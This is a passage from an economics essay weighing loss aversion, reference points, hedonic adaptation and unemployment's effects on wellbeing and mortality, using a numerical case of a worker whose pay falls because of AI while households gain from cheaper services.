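Other people respond by changing what they do. Someone who was buying exactly r units to avoid a loss will now buy a little less. This is the behavioural effect. If loss aversion is a real preference, that person was already choosing well, and a small step away from a best choice makes almost no difference. If it is a bias, the person was buying too much out of a misplaced fear, and buying less is an improvement. The effect on welfare of raising r by a small amount is therefore

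−(1 − π)·v_x·x_r + π·v_r

where v_x is what one more unit of x adds to the loss term, x_r is how far the person's choice of x moves with r, and v_r is what a higher r does to the loss term directly. (A slightly different formula covers people who sit exactly at r, but it splits into the same two effects.) With simple loss aversion, neither effect of a higher r is ever positive. So a lower reference point makes people better off, or at least no worse off, whichever value of π the planner picks.

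The same logic applies to a displaced worker looking for a job. Here x is the pay in the next job, and the extra months of searching needed to find higher pay take the place of its price. Someone whose reference point is $120,000 may turn down offers of $100,000 and keep looking, and Reck and Seibold cite field evidence of reference dependence in job search. If the reference point drops to $100,000, the worker accepts sooner. If loss aversion is a bias, the worker gains by not wasting months on the search, and if it is a real preference, the worker gains because $100,000 no longer feels like a loss.

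However, the agreement is only about direction, not size. In the simple model, the choices of a worker who can find no job paying more than $80,000 no longer respond to small changes in the reference point, so the behavioural effect is zero. With λ = 2, lowering that worker's reference point from $120,000 to $100,000 is worth $20,000 to them if loss aversion is a real preference, and nothing if it is a bias. For people far below their former earnings, who matter most here, the result again depends fully on the judgement about π.

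The result can also reverse, because it requires no diminishing sensitivity. With diminishing sensitivity, a reference point far above what someone has only weakly affects their choices, so raising it can make a biased person better off. Reck and Seibold say that this matters mainly for extreme gains and losses, but losing a career is an extreme loss. The result also reverses if people undervalue gains rather than overweight losses, which would produce the same choices. Reck and Seibold set this possibility aside because of the brain studies. Their published abstract is more cautious than the 2022 version. The earlier abstract called the improvement from lower reference points robust, while the published one reports gains from "local" increases in the German retirement age.

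### The German retirement age

Germany's pension system sets a normal retirement age, which was 65 for people born in 1946. They were about thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reached that age than a smooth pattern would predict, even though each further year of work would have raised their pension by 6 percent. Reck and Seibold infer that workers treat 65 as a reference point and see work after it as a loss of leisure, which they estimate at 46 percent of gross pay. By that estimate, for someone on the average wage of about €2,400 a month, each month of work past 65 feels about €1,100 worse than the ordinary burden of working.

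Raising the normal retirement age therefore lowers the amount of retirement that people feel entitled to. Reck and Seibold simulated an increase from 65 to 66 and compared it with raising the bonus for late retirement from 6 to 10.4 percent a year. They set the bonus so that both reforms would delay retirement by an average of 4.5 months.

| Reform (euros per worker, valued at age 65) | Public budget | Worker, if a bias | Worker, if a real preference | Total, if a bias | Total, if a real preference |
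| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal age 66, pensions not cut | +6,358 | +1,280 | +2,391 | +7,638 | +8,749 |
| Normal age 66, with the usual pension cut | +10,017 | −2,379 | −1,268 | +7,638 | +8,749 |
| Normal age 66, workers also averse to losing consumption | +7,686 | −56 | −4,973 | +7,630 | +2,713 |
| Bigger bonus for retiring late | −1,741 | +9,960 | +1,217 | +8,219 | −523 |

Raising the normal retirement age has a positive total welfare effect in every case, as the theory predicts for a lower reference point. The bonus leaves the reference point at 65 and pays people to work past that age. It looks very beneficial if their reluctance to do so was a mistake, and slightly harmful if it was not.

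The results for workers are less favorable. German law ties full pensions to the normal retirement age, so in practice raising that age also cuts pensions for people who retire before it. With that link, the average worker ends up worse off whether or not loss aversion counts as welfare, and the gain to the public budget exceeds the total gain. Reck and Seibold get a similar outcome when workers also dislike falling short of the consumption they associate with retiring on time. They weight everyone's welfare equally and leave distribution aside, so a reform can raise their total even when the person whose expectations it lowered is worse off.

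Reck and Seibold explain that the totals with and without loss feelings are also unusually close because so many Germans retire exactly at 65. The totals would lie further apart if more people were already past their reference point, as many workers would be after a wave of displacement.

Reck and Seibold do not recommend setting the retirement age as high as possible, though the simple model, taken literally, implies it. Workers would eventually feel losses in consumption, and people might not believe a government that declared 80 the normal retirement age.

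### Warning workers about AI

Warnings might lower workers' expectations about pay, as a higher retirement age lowers their expectations about leisure. If employers, governments and AI developers tell well-paid workers to expect less, and the workers believe them, a later fall in pay would disappoint them less. Reck and Seibold's result seems to support giving such warnings.

Warnings might not move the reference point at all. Researchers disagree about where reference points come from, and Reck and Seibold list the status quo, goals, expectations and past experience among the candidates. If workers compare their pay with what they earned last year, a warning won't change how the loss feels. Forecasts about AI also contradict each other, whereas a retirement age is a single number in an official letter.

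Suppose that loss aversion depends on expectations, and that a warning convinces the worker completely. With λ = 2, the unexpected fall in pay counted as $80,000, half of it disappointment, so the warning halves the harm. With Walasek's figure of 1.31, the warning removes about a quarter of the harm. In both cases $40,000 of harm remains, because rent and groceries cost the same whether or not the worker expected the pay cut.

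Early warning may not reduce the total loss, because bad news hurts when it arrives. In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2009 model, people feel a loss whenever they have to lower their expectations of future consumption. In a simplified version, a worker who was sure of $120,000 and now hears that there is an even chance of $80,000 immediately suffers a disappointment of $20,000, and another $20,000 if the cut comes. The total is the same $40,000 as for a worker who had no warning. If the cut never comes, the warned worker has suffered $20,000 of disappointment for nothing. Forecasts that swing back and forth would be worse, because each new piece of bad news hurts again. Early warning reduces the total only if news about distant pay hurts less than news about next month's, which the model allows.

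The stronger case for warnings is that workers who know what is coming can save, put off buying a bigger house, retrain, or move to another employer while their skills are still in demand. If a worker uses two years' notice to find a job at $95,000 instead of $80,000, the extra $15,000 a year is a gain in ordinary income whatever the value of λ, and whether loss aversion is a bias, a real preference or a laboratory artefact.

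Whether a warning excuses the harm is a separate question. If a loss counts for less when people expect it, a firm could reduce the measured harm from its product by frightening workers in advance. Kőszegi and Rabin require expectations to be rational, according to Reck and Seibold partly because people would otherwise prefer the lowest reference point they could get. Under that requirement, exaggerated warnings would not reduce the measured harm. But a firm that announces it will automate a job, and then does so, has given a true warning. That warning at best makes the loss easier to bear, and the firm still caused it.

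Measuring losses against expectations becomes harder to defend over time. Some people now in their early twenties expected careers in programming and are disappointed. Those ten years younger may grow up without that expectation, and if AI has shrunk the profession by then, they will earn just as little and feel no loss. Measured against expectations, the harm will have disappeared, although nobody's income has improved. Amartya Sen has long made a similar objection to judging poor people's lives by how content they say they are, since people with few prospects often learn to want little. To measure the harm to the younger group, one has to compare their incomes with what they would have earned without AI, whatever they expected.

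## How far people get used to income gains and losses

Hedonic adaptation is the return of wellbeing towards its earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances. If the worker whose pay falls from $120,000 to $80,000 adapts, the disappointment fades even though the pay stays lower, so any extra weight on the loss should shrink with time. The households may adapt too, and soon take their $1,000 a year for granted.

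### From lottery winners to panel surveys

The best-known early evidence comes from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bullman, which compared 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in a lottery with 22 people who had not, and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the people who had won nothing. As Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, the accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group, although still above the middle of the scale. The study therefore doesn't show that people get over almost anything, though it became a standard citation for that idea. The researchers also had no ratings from before the win or the accident, so they could not observe anyone adapting.

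Panel surveys, which question the same people every year, largely solve that problem. Members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, which began in 1984, rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Researchers can compare each person's ratings across years, which removes the influence of anything fixed, such as a cheerful temperament. To measure adaptation, they test whether income from one or more years ago still helps to explain satisfaction today.

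Later panel studies have loosened the idea of a fixed level of happiness. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* summarises the revised view, in which people start from different levels, adapt at different speeds, and sometimes settle permanently at a new level, as many do after losing a job.

### How long a change in income lasts

Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007) applied this method to income in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*. They related the satisfaction ratings of 3,818 West Germans between 1985 and 2000 to household income after tax in the same year and each of the four years before. A rise in income to about 2.7 times its previous level (one unit in logarithms) went with 0.23 extra points of satisfaction in the first year. If the rise was permanent, the effect was 0.19 a year later, and 0.12, 0.06 and 0.08 in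 the three years after that. About two-thirds of the effect had gone after four years.

By these estimates, a fall from $120,000 to $80,000 would lower the worker's satisfaction by 0.09 points in the first year and by 0.03 points after four years, both small on a scale of 0 to 10. But the estimates come mostly from small income changes. Household incomes changed by 14 percent on average from one year to the next, and two-fifths of the changes were below 6 percent, so applying the estimates to the loss of a third of someone's pay means extrapolating beyond most of the data.

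The estimates are also imprecise. Di Tella and colleagues could rule out zero adaptation, but not complete adaptation. When they included three past years in the equation instead of four, more than half of the first-year effect remained. Women, left-wing voters and employees adapted to income, while men, right-wing voters and the self-employed showed little sign of it. Unlike the effect of higher pay, the effect of a more prestigious job did not fade.

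Evidence from lotteries suggests that people adapt less to income gains than Brickman's study implied. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. Chance decides who wins, so their design comes much closer to an experiment than a panel survey does. The winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking after more than a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. Winners can spread a large prize over many years, so it resembles a lasting rise in income more than most of the yearly fluctuations in the German data do. Large losses, such as a third of a person's pay, aren't assigned by lottery, and there is no evidence of this quality on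 them.

How long people enjoy a rise in income may also depend on how much they had before. Di Tella and MacCulloch report in *Happiness Adaptation to Income Beyond Basic Needs* that rich and poor people adapt to income differently. For wealthy Germans, and in the richer half of European countries, higher income did not bring lasting happiness, apparently because people got used to it, though this could take more than five years. That pattern would favour the poorer households, whose satisfaction from a gain would last longer than a well-paid worker's satisfaction from the top part of a salary.

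### Falls in income against equal rises

Di Tella and colleagues' four-year estimates assume that a fall in income lowers wellbeing as much as an equal rise increases it. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) estimated the effects of rises and falls separately, using a German panel of 28,723 people from 2001 to 2009 and a British panel of 20,570. The study compared each person's wellbeing with the year before and adjusted for changes in employment, health and family. It measured income in logarithms so that diminishing marginal utility would not be mistaken for loss aversion.

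In Germany, a one-unit rise in log income was associated with a 0.05 standard deviation rise in life satisfaction, and an equal fall in income with a 0.11 drop. In the British panel, which measured psychological distress, higher income did not significantly reduce distress, but lower income raised it. Boyce and colleagues conclude that actual losses, not just imagined ones, affect well-being more than equal gains. This counts against Kermer's view that people are wrong to expect losses to affect them more than gains.

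In the numerical case, their German equation implies that the worker's satisfaction falls by about 0.1 points on the 10-point scale, about two and a half times as much as an equal proportional rise would have raised it. Each of the 40 households gains less than 0.005 points, but together they gain 0.18. The households' gains therefore outweigh the worker's loss by a factor of 1.9, compared with 4.8 under logarithmic utility without loss aversion. Adding up points in this way assumes that a step on the scale means the same for everyone.

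Both figures cover only the first year. Boyce and colleagues compared incomes from one year to the next, so they could not tell whether a fall still hurts more than a rise pleases after five years. A follow-up, *Individual differences in loss aversion* (2016), found that the link between income and satisfaction came mainly from a subset of people who were strongly affected by losses. Most workers may therefore barely react to a pay cut while a few suffer badly, in which case the average describes hardly anyone.

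The earlier German data gave a weaker result. In Di Tella and colleagues' main test, falls in income mattered about twice as much as rises, but chance could explain the difference. The difference was clear in another test comparing this year's income with next year's. They judged the effect economically small, partly because it was temporary.

Whole countries show a similar asymmetry. In *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2017) estimated separate effects for years when the economy grew and years when it shrank. They used three large surveys: the Gallup World Poll in more than 150 countries, the Eurobarometer in 15 European countries from 1973 to 2013, and a health survey of 2.3 million Americans.

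| Survey | Effect of 1% contraction (standard deviations) | Effect of 1% growth | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup World Poll, 2005–2013 | −0.014 | +0.002 (chance could explain it) | 5.8 |
| Eurobarometer, 1973–2013 | −0.058 | +0.009 | 6.3 |
| American health survey, 2005–2010 | −0.005 | +0.003 | 1.5 |

The American ratio is much lower than the others, though De Neve and colleagues found a stronger asymmetry when they allowed for a one-quarter delay. *The asymmetric effects of macroeconomic performance on happiness* (Beja, 2017) also found that a recession can hurt at least twice as much as growth helps. Beja used the Eurobarometer too, so this result checks the method but adds little independent evidence.

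A recession is a poor model of the worker's loss, because it also frightens people who keep their pay and puts others out of work. When De Neve and colleagues took unemployment into account, the effect of a contraction shrank by about a third in Europe and a fifth worldwide. AI could also cut some people's pay while the economy grows, and national growth figures would not show their loss.

De Neve and colleagues also found that growth below a country's average for the previous ten years hurt more than growth above it helped, so people seem to judge the present against recent experience. Each additional year of a long recession did more damage than the one before. If people were getting used to lower incomes, the damage should have shrunk, although dwindling savings presumably added to it.

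### Getting used to it, or grading differently

Suppose the worker rates life as 8 before the pay cut, 7 in the year after it and 8 again five years later. The worker may have got used to $80,000 and feel as good as before. Or the worker may still feel worse but have a humbler idea of what a good life is, and so give an 8 to a life they would once have rated 7. Fabian (2021) calls the second possibility scale norming in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, and compares it to two teachers who think an essay is equally good but give it different marks.

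Prati and Senik write the two possibilities as formulas:

adaptation: rating = f(h(c, r))

a shifting scale: rating = f(h(c), r)

Here c is income, r is the standard against which people judge it, h is how satisfied they really feel, and f turns that feeling into the rating they give. In the first formula the standard changes the feeling, and in the second it changes only the rating. Yearly ratings alone are not enough to tell the two formulas apart.

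Tongan migrants to New Zealand show how large the problem can be. New Zealand gives visas to some Tongans by lottery, and most winners end up with much higher incomes. Steven Stillman and colleagues asked applicants to place themselves on a ladder from poorest to richest. According to Fabian, the migrants placed themselves no higher than applicants who had lost the lottery and stayed in Tonga, but 0.75 steps above where they remembered being before they left.

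Prati and Senik used such memories to correct ratings over time. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, they rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. Life satisfaction therefore improved by 0.23 points according to the yearly ratings, but by 0.89 according to people's memories. Prati and Senik argue that faulty memory explains little of that gap. When they asked Americans to recall a rating from two weeks earlier, people remembered it as only 0.12 points lower than it was. After the correction, satisfaction in the United States roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008, or rose even more, depending on how the scale had changed.

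The correction works only if people remember how satisfied they were. Richard Easterlin, the economist who first noticed that average happiness stays flat as countries grow richer, thought that people instead recall what they used to earn and judge how they would feel about that income today. If so, much of the corrected rise comes from the correction itself, and Americans may really have adapted to higher incomes.

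Losses raise the same difficulty. Using British panel data, Kaiser (2021) found in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* that events that raise or lower people's satisfaction usually shift their standards for rating it in the same direction, and that unemployment and widowhood shift those standards strongly. If people lower their standards when their lives get worse, a recovering rating partly hides a loss that they still feel. Some of the fading that Di Tella and colleagues measured may then be a change in standards, and both the worker's loss and the households' gains would last longer than the ratings suggest.

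### A reference point that follows income

A small model helps to show what adaptation does to the comparison. Suppose that each year the worker's reference point closes a fraction δ (delta) of its distance from actual pay:

next year's reference point = r + δ(c − r)

The reference point r starts at $120,000 and c stays at $80,000, so the first gap is $40,000. With δ = 0.5, r drops to $100,000 in the second year and $90,000 in the third, so the gap shrinks to $20,000, then $10,000, and so on. The yearly gaps add up to $80,000. For any δ above zero, the total is the first gap divided by δ.

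The lost pay continues after the disappointment fades. With λ = 2, a loss counts double in its first year, but over 25 years the disappointment raises the undiscounted loss only from $1 million to $1.08 million.

| Share of the gap that closes each year (δ) | Gap in years 1, 2 and 3 | Total gap over 25 years | Weight on the loss over 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $40,000, $40,000, $40,000 | $1,000,000 | 2.00 |
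| 0.1 | $40,000, $36,000, $32,400 | $371,000 | 1.37 |
| 0.25 | $40,000, $30,000, $22,500 | $160,000 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | $40,000, $20,000, $10,000 | $80,000 | 1.08 |

The German estimates suggest that δ is closer to 0.5 than to 0.1. If the 0.08 points that remained after four years are the lasting benefit of income, the part that fades starts at 0.15 points, falls to 0.11 and then 0.04, and is gone by the fourth year. These numbers are too rough to estimate δ precisely, and if people changed how they use the scale, the true value would be lower.

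The households adapt too. If their reference points move at the same speed as the worker's, each household's income exceeds its reference point by $1,000 in the first year, $500 in the second, and so on. That adds up to $2,000 per household, or $80,000 for all 40. Adaptation then shrinks the worker's disappointment and the households' pleasure in the same proportion, so the fact that the worker will get used to the loss doesn't strengthen the households' case.

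The comparison changes if people get used to gains and losses at different speeds. With δ = 0.25 for the worker and 0.5 for the households, the worker's gaps add up to $160,000 and the households' to $80,000, so getting used to losses half as fast has the same effect as doubling λ. Easterlin raised the extreme possibility that people's aspirations might rise with their incomes and never come down, so that every gain would soon feel normal and every loss would go on hurting. The growing damage in long recessions fits that idea, but the Swedish lottery results do not, because the winners' gains did not come to feel normal. The comparison needs separate speeds for lasting rises and lasting falls in income, which none of the studies described here estimated.

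### Slowing a change or forbidding it

If the worker's disappointment fades, it is a weak reason to ban the change permanently. With logarithmic utility, the households in the numerical case gain 1.95 units a year and the worker loses 0.41, a net gain of 1.55 in every year that the change lasts. With λ = 2 and δ = 0.5, the worker's disappointment totals about 0.8 units, mostly in the first few years. A ban would give up 1.55 units a year to prevent a one-time harm of about 0.8. A ban looks better in the variant with the shareholder, but only because the worker's loss from lower income exceeds the shareholder's gain even before disappointment is counted.

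The case for slowing the change is stronger, though it doesn't follow automatically from the model. Suppose pay falls by $10,000 a year for four years instead of by $40,000 at once. With δ = 0.5, the gap is $10,000, $15,000, $17,500 and $18,750 in those four years, and then it halves each year. Slowing the fall cuts the worst year's gap by more than half, but the gaps still add up to $80,000.

Whether a slower fall reduces the harm depends on how harm grows with the size of the gap. If it grows with the square of the gap, because a sudden large fall forces people to sell a house or default on a loan, the four-step version roughly halves the total. If each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, as in Kahneman and Tversky's value function, several small disappointments hurt more than one large one, and a gradual fall is slightly worse. The practical argument is stronger than the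 psychological one, because a slower fall gives the worker time to reduce the loss itself, as an early warning does. But the delay costs the households a total of $60,000 in savings on services over the first three years.

### People who have learned to want little

The calculations so far measure how much an income matters by how people feel. This leaves them open to Amartya Sen's objection that people with few prospects often learn to want little, because constant discontent would be unbearable. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that people have shaped to fit their circumstances.

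Sen's best-known example is a health survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers and 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows in India generally had less food and medical care than men. Sen later pointed to the state of Kerala, where people lived longer than other Indians but also reported more illness. They had more schooling and more access to doctors, so they were better able to recognise illness. In both places, using reported illness to decide who needed help would have sent it to the wrong people.

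One reply is that poor people generally do not say they are content. De Neve and colleagues note that average life satisfaction across countries rises roughly in line with the logarithm of income per head, and Di Tella and colleagues found that extra income mattered more to poorer Germans than to richer ones. Poverty therefore does show up in ratings, though they may understate it. Scale norming can partly reconcile this with Sen's examples. A widow in Singur could have felt ill and still called her health good because she compared it with that of the widows around her.

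Other replies concern respect. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that coming to prefer what is within reach can be reasonable, as when someone with a disability finds new pursuits and values them for their own sake. An official who dismisses poor people's stated wishes as adaptations may be replacing their judgement with the official's own. Serene Khader, who has written about adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, regards some preferences as suspect when they conflict with a person's basic flourishing. But she thinks the response should be to work out alternatives with the people concerned, not to overrule them.

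Sen proposes judging lives by what people are able to do and be, such as staying healthy, reading, or taking part in public life, and using their feelings as only part of the evidence. For the numerical case, that would mean asking what $1,000 lets a household do. A family that has stopped expecting to see a doctor may not miss one, and may not value a cheap medical service much until it has used it.

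A worker whose income falls from $120,000 to $80,000 may get used to it but still cannot buy what the higher income bought. A planner who ignores poor people's contentment should therefore not use the worker's contentment to dismiss the loss. But the planner should not give the loss extra weight because of the worker's past comfort either. Judged by feelings alone, losing $40,000 matters a great deal to someone who had come to expect $120,000, while gaining $1,000 may matter little to a household that had learned to expect nothing, so part of the worker's claim would come from having been better off to begin with.

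## Wellbeing after losing a job

The worker in the numerical case keeps a job and loses only pay. By the German estimates, that lowers life satisfaction by about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Losing the job as well lowers it by roughly ten times as much. Most of the extra harm does not come from the lost pay, so weighting lost dollars more heavily is an awkward way to represent it.

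### Before, during and after unemployment

Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, followed people aged 16 to 60 in the German Socio-Economic Panel from 1984 to 2003, during which 1,087 men and 1,019 women became unemployed. The researchers compared each person's life satisfaction ratings across years, holding household income, health and family circumstances constant. They tracked layoffs separately, counting anyone who had lost a job through dismissal or a plant closure, even if they soon found another.

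| Time | Men, unemployment | Women, unemployment | Men, layoff | Women, layoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 years before | −0.20 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Last year before | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| First year | −0.76 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| 1–2 years after | −0.78 | −0.34 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| 2–3 years after | −0.59 | −0.34 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| 3–4 years after | −0.67 | −0.49 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
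| 4–5 years after | −0.85 | −0.34 | −0.11 | +0.18 |
| 5 or more years after | −0.52 | −0.15 | +0.06 | 0.00 |

From the first year on, the unemployment columns cover only people still out of work. The baseline is being outside the labour force, for instance as a student. Men with jobs rated their lives 0.23 points above that baseline. The first year of unemployment therefore lowered men's ratings by about one point compared with having a job, and women's by about 0.55.

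Men who stayed unemployed hardly recovered, and women recovered a little after four years. The later figures are based on few people because most spells of unemployment were short. Clark and colleagues had 1,089 observations of men in their first year of unemployment, 337 in their second and 70 of men out of work for five years or more. Kaiser found that unemployed people lower their standards for rating their lives, which should have raised their ratings, so the lack of recovery is more striking.

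Wellbeing starts to fall before the job ends. In their last year at work, men who were about to become unemployed rated their lives 0.27 points below their usual level. They may have been dreading the loss, which would support the worry that early warnings bring some of the harm forward. But a firm that is about to cut staff may also be an unpleasant place to work.

What happens after people find new jobs is less clear. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), by Richard Lucas and colleagues, used 15 years of data from the same panel, covering more than 24,000 people. Satisfaction fell sharply when people became unemployed and then rose again, but on average it did not fully recover, even after they had found work. People who had been unemployed before reacted as badly to a new spell as people who hadn't. The layoff columns in the table suggest a fuller recovery.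 Men who had lost a job through dismissal or closure were back at their usual level after two years, and women after one.

The same four researchers wrote both papers, so the disagreement probably comes from what they compared. Someone who loses a job on Friday and starts another on Monday counts as laid off in the later paper but never enters unemployment in the earlier one. The later paper also compares people with the same income and employment status, so the effect of a worse-paid new job would not show up as a scar, although Clark and colleagues found much the same pattern when they dropped the controls for income and health. The most natural reading is that time out of work causes most of the harm, and that losing a job does little lasting harm to people who quickly find another.

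Clark and Georgellis repeated the analysis in 2013 with eighteen years of British data. People adapted quickly and completely to marriage, divorce and widowhood, but not to unemployment. The pattern was the same for life satisfaction and for a twelve-question measure of psychological health, so it is not limited to German respondents or to one survey question.

### Lost pay and lost work

Even with income held constant, unemployment lowers a man's satisfaction about eleven times as much as the worker's pay cut would, so having a job matters a great deal apart from the pay.

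The best-known account of what people lose besides income when they lose a job comes from Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who studied an Austrian village after its textile mill closed around 1930. She argued that people take jobs for the wage, but that a job also structures their day, brings them into contact with people outside the family, ties them to a shared purpose, gives them status, and keeps them active. Clubs, churches and schools can provide some of these, but for most adults only a job provides all of them. If Jahoda was right, money alone should do little for the wellbeing of people without work, and work should improve their wellbeing even when their income stays the same.

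*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested whether paid work improves wellbeing more than the same amount of cash. The experiment involved 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who may not legally take formal jobs and are mostly idle in the camps. The researchers randomly assigned them to do paid surveying work, receive the same value in cash each week without working, or receive neither. Work raised psychological wellbeing much more than cash did, though the benefits of work were concentrated among men. In an earlier version of the paper, cash alone did not improve wellbeing at all, although each weekly payment was more than twice the recipients' initial savings. Two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

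This is the strongest evidence that the work itself matters, because chance decided who worked. Its participants had been idle for a long time, though, and a first job after that may do more good than a lost job does harm. But the result does not depend on wealth. The participants were very poor, so extra cash ought to have mattered more to them than to a programmer. The result also means that cheaper services do little to make up for losing a job to AI, whether the worker is a call-centre agent in Manila or someone well paid.

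Status seems to be a large part of what the unemployed lose. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) studied Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. People of working age are expected to have a job if they are able to do one, but retired people are not. If the unemployed suffer because they fall short of that expectation, they should feel better when they retire, even though they still have no job. According to the account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), their satisfaction did rise by about 0.3 points, around twice the gain from getting married, while people who retired from a job saw no change. The gain was larger for men and, as Hetschko and colleagues report on a poster, for those who had not chosen when to retire. They write in a VoxEU article that retirement brought satisfaction back to where it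 had been before the last spell of unemployment.

Retirement also ends the search for a job, which many people find miserable, and a pension may be a steadier income than unemployment benefit. Still, no other change of circumstances lets researchers see so clearly what happens when people remain jobless but are no longer expected to work.

This bears on Reck and Seibold's model, which implied that a lower reference point makes people better off, or at least no worse off. A German who retires from unemployment in effect has a new standard to meet, and reports a better life without finding a new job. Early retirement may therefore repair much of the damage for someone aged 63 at modest cost, but there is no equally respectable label for a displaced 35-year-old.

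### Low satisfaction, ordinary days

How people judge their lives can differ from how their days feel. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) measured both in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*. In 2008 they interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. Each person made a diary of the previous day's activities, about a dozen on average. For each activity, they rated four pleasant feelings, such as being relaxed, and four unpleasant ones, such as being frustrated, from 0 to 10. The researchers subtracted the average unpleasant score from the average pleasant one, then weighted the results by how long each activity lasted to get a single score for the day's mood.

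| | Employed | Unemployed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 7.11 | 4.58 |
| Mood over the day | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Share of waking time when the strongest feeling was unpleasant | 15% | 17% |
| Satisfaction with activities, averaged over the day | 7.23 | 7.04 |

The two groups differed by two and a half points in life satisfaction, but the differences in how their days felt could all be due to chance.

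Unemployed people enjoyed almost everything less, including meals, television and time with friends. If employees had kept their own schedules but felt during each activity as the unemployed did, their mood would have dropped from 4.23 to 3.78. But the unemployed spent nearly twice as long with friends as employees did, and they did not spend six hours a day at work, which employees ranked among the least pleasant things they did. This difference in schedules raised the mood of the unemployed by 0.46, which offset the whole drop. On Sundays, when few people work, employees felt better than the unemployed.

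Knabe and colleagues think that unemployed people get used to their new daily lives but still see a job as part of a good life. Their survey interviewed people only once, so it cannot show how anyone's mood changed after losing a job. All the unemployed participants were on means-tested benefits, and only about 15 percent of those approached took part. The most depressed people may have been the least willing to describe a whole day to a stranger.

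A later study, Hoang and Knabe's *Time use, unemployment, and well-being* (2021), avoids the problem of recruiting at job centres by using nationally representative British data. They again found that unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives, enjoyed most activities less, and spent more time on the enjoyable ones. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they concluded that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when asked to reflect on their lives.

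In the numerical case, the result can depend on whether wellbeing is measured by life satisfaction or daily mood. By Boyce and colleagues' estimates, the 40 households together gain about 0.18 points of life satisfaction in the first year and the worker loses about 0.1 from the pay cut, a net gain of 0.08. Suppose the worker, a man, is also unemployed for six months before finding the job at $80,000. At one point per year of unemployment, he loses another half point, and the net gain would take about six years to make up for it, or longer if people get used to changes in income. If he never finds another job, his loss exceeds the households' gains for as long as he is unemployed. Measured by daily mood, the six months cause no loss, and the households' gains exceed his loss from the start. Raising λ from 1.3 to 2 affects the result much less than the choice of measure does.

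Even on the less favourable measure, the result is a poor argument for loss aversion. The worker's satisfaction falls because they are without work, which is also true of a 23-year-old who never got a first job. Extra weight on lost income would instead favour a manager who takes a pay cut but keeps the job, and who suffers least.

### Earnings and health years later

Displaced workers usually find another job, but often a worse one. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania had lasting earnings losses that averaged 25 percent a year. For someone on $120,000, that would be $30,000 a year, close to the loss in the numerical case. Losses are smaller for the unemployed in general. *Is Unemployment Really Scarring?* (2000), which used British data from 1991 to 1997, found that men who returned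 to work after unemployment earned about 6 percent less in their first year back than similar men who had moved directly between jobs. Long-serving workers lose more, probably because they had more tied to the old job, such as seniority and knowledge of the firm.

Some displaced workers also die sooner. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvanian earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, the risk of dying in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A normal yearly risk of 4 in 1,000, for example, would rise to 6 to 8 in 1,000. The effect fell quickly, but twenty years later the yearly risk was still 10 to 15 percent higher. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life if the increase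 lasted.

Sick workers may be more likely to lose their jobs, so an illness seen after a job loss may have started before it. Studies of workplace closures reduce this problem because healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together. In Sweden, Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie found that men's risk of dying rose by 44 percent in the first four years after a closure. They found no effect on women, and none on men after those four years. Using Dutch records, *Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality* also found that older men with steady careers were 0.6 percentage points more likely to die within five years if their firm closed suddenly.

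The evidence for an early rise in men's deaths therefore looks strong, but the evidence for an effect twenty years later comes mainly from Pennsylvania. Sweden and the Netherlands have public health coverage and more generous benefits than the United States, where many workers lose their health insurance when they lose their jobs. That may explain part of the difference, but none of these studies tests it.

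These deaths show that daily mood is an incomplete measure of the harm from losing a job. If a man enjoys his days after losing his job but dies a year early, neither a diary nor a satisfaction rating would record the lost year. The deaths also show that money matters more than the satisfaction figures suggest. Workers whose earnings fell further had larger increases in mortality, and Sullivan and von Wachter found the same link when they predicted each worker's loss from the pay premium in the old industry or firm. So a cut in pay may harm health even when the worker quickly finds another job.

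### Whether high earners lose more

In dollars they obviously do. A loss of 13 percent is $15,600 a year for someone on $120,000 and $3,900 for someone on $30,000.

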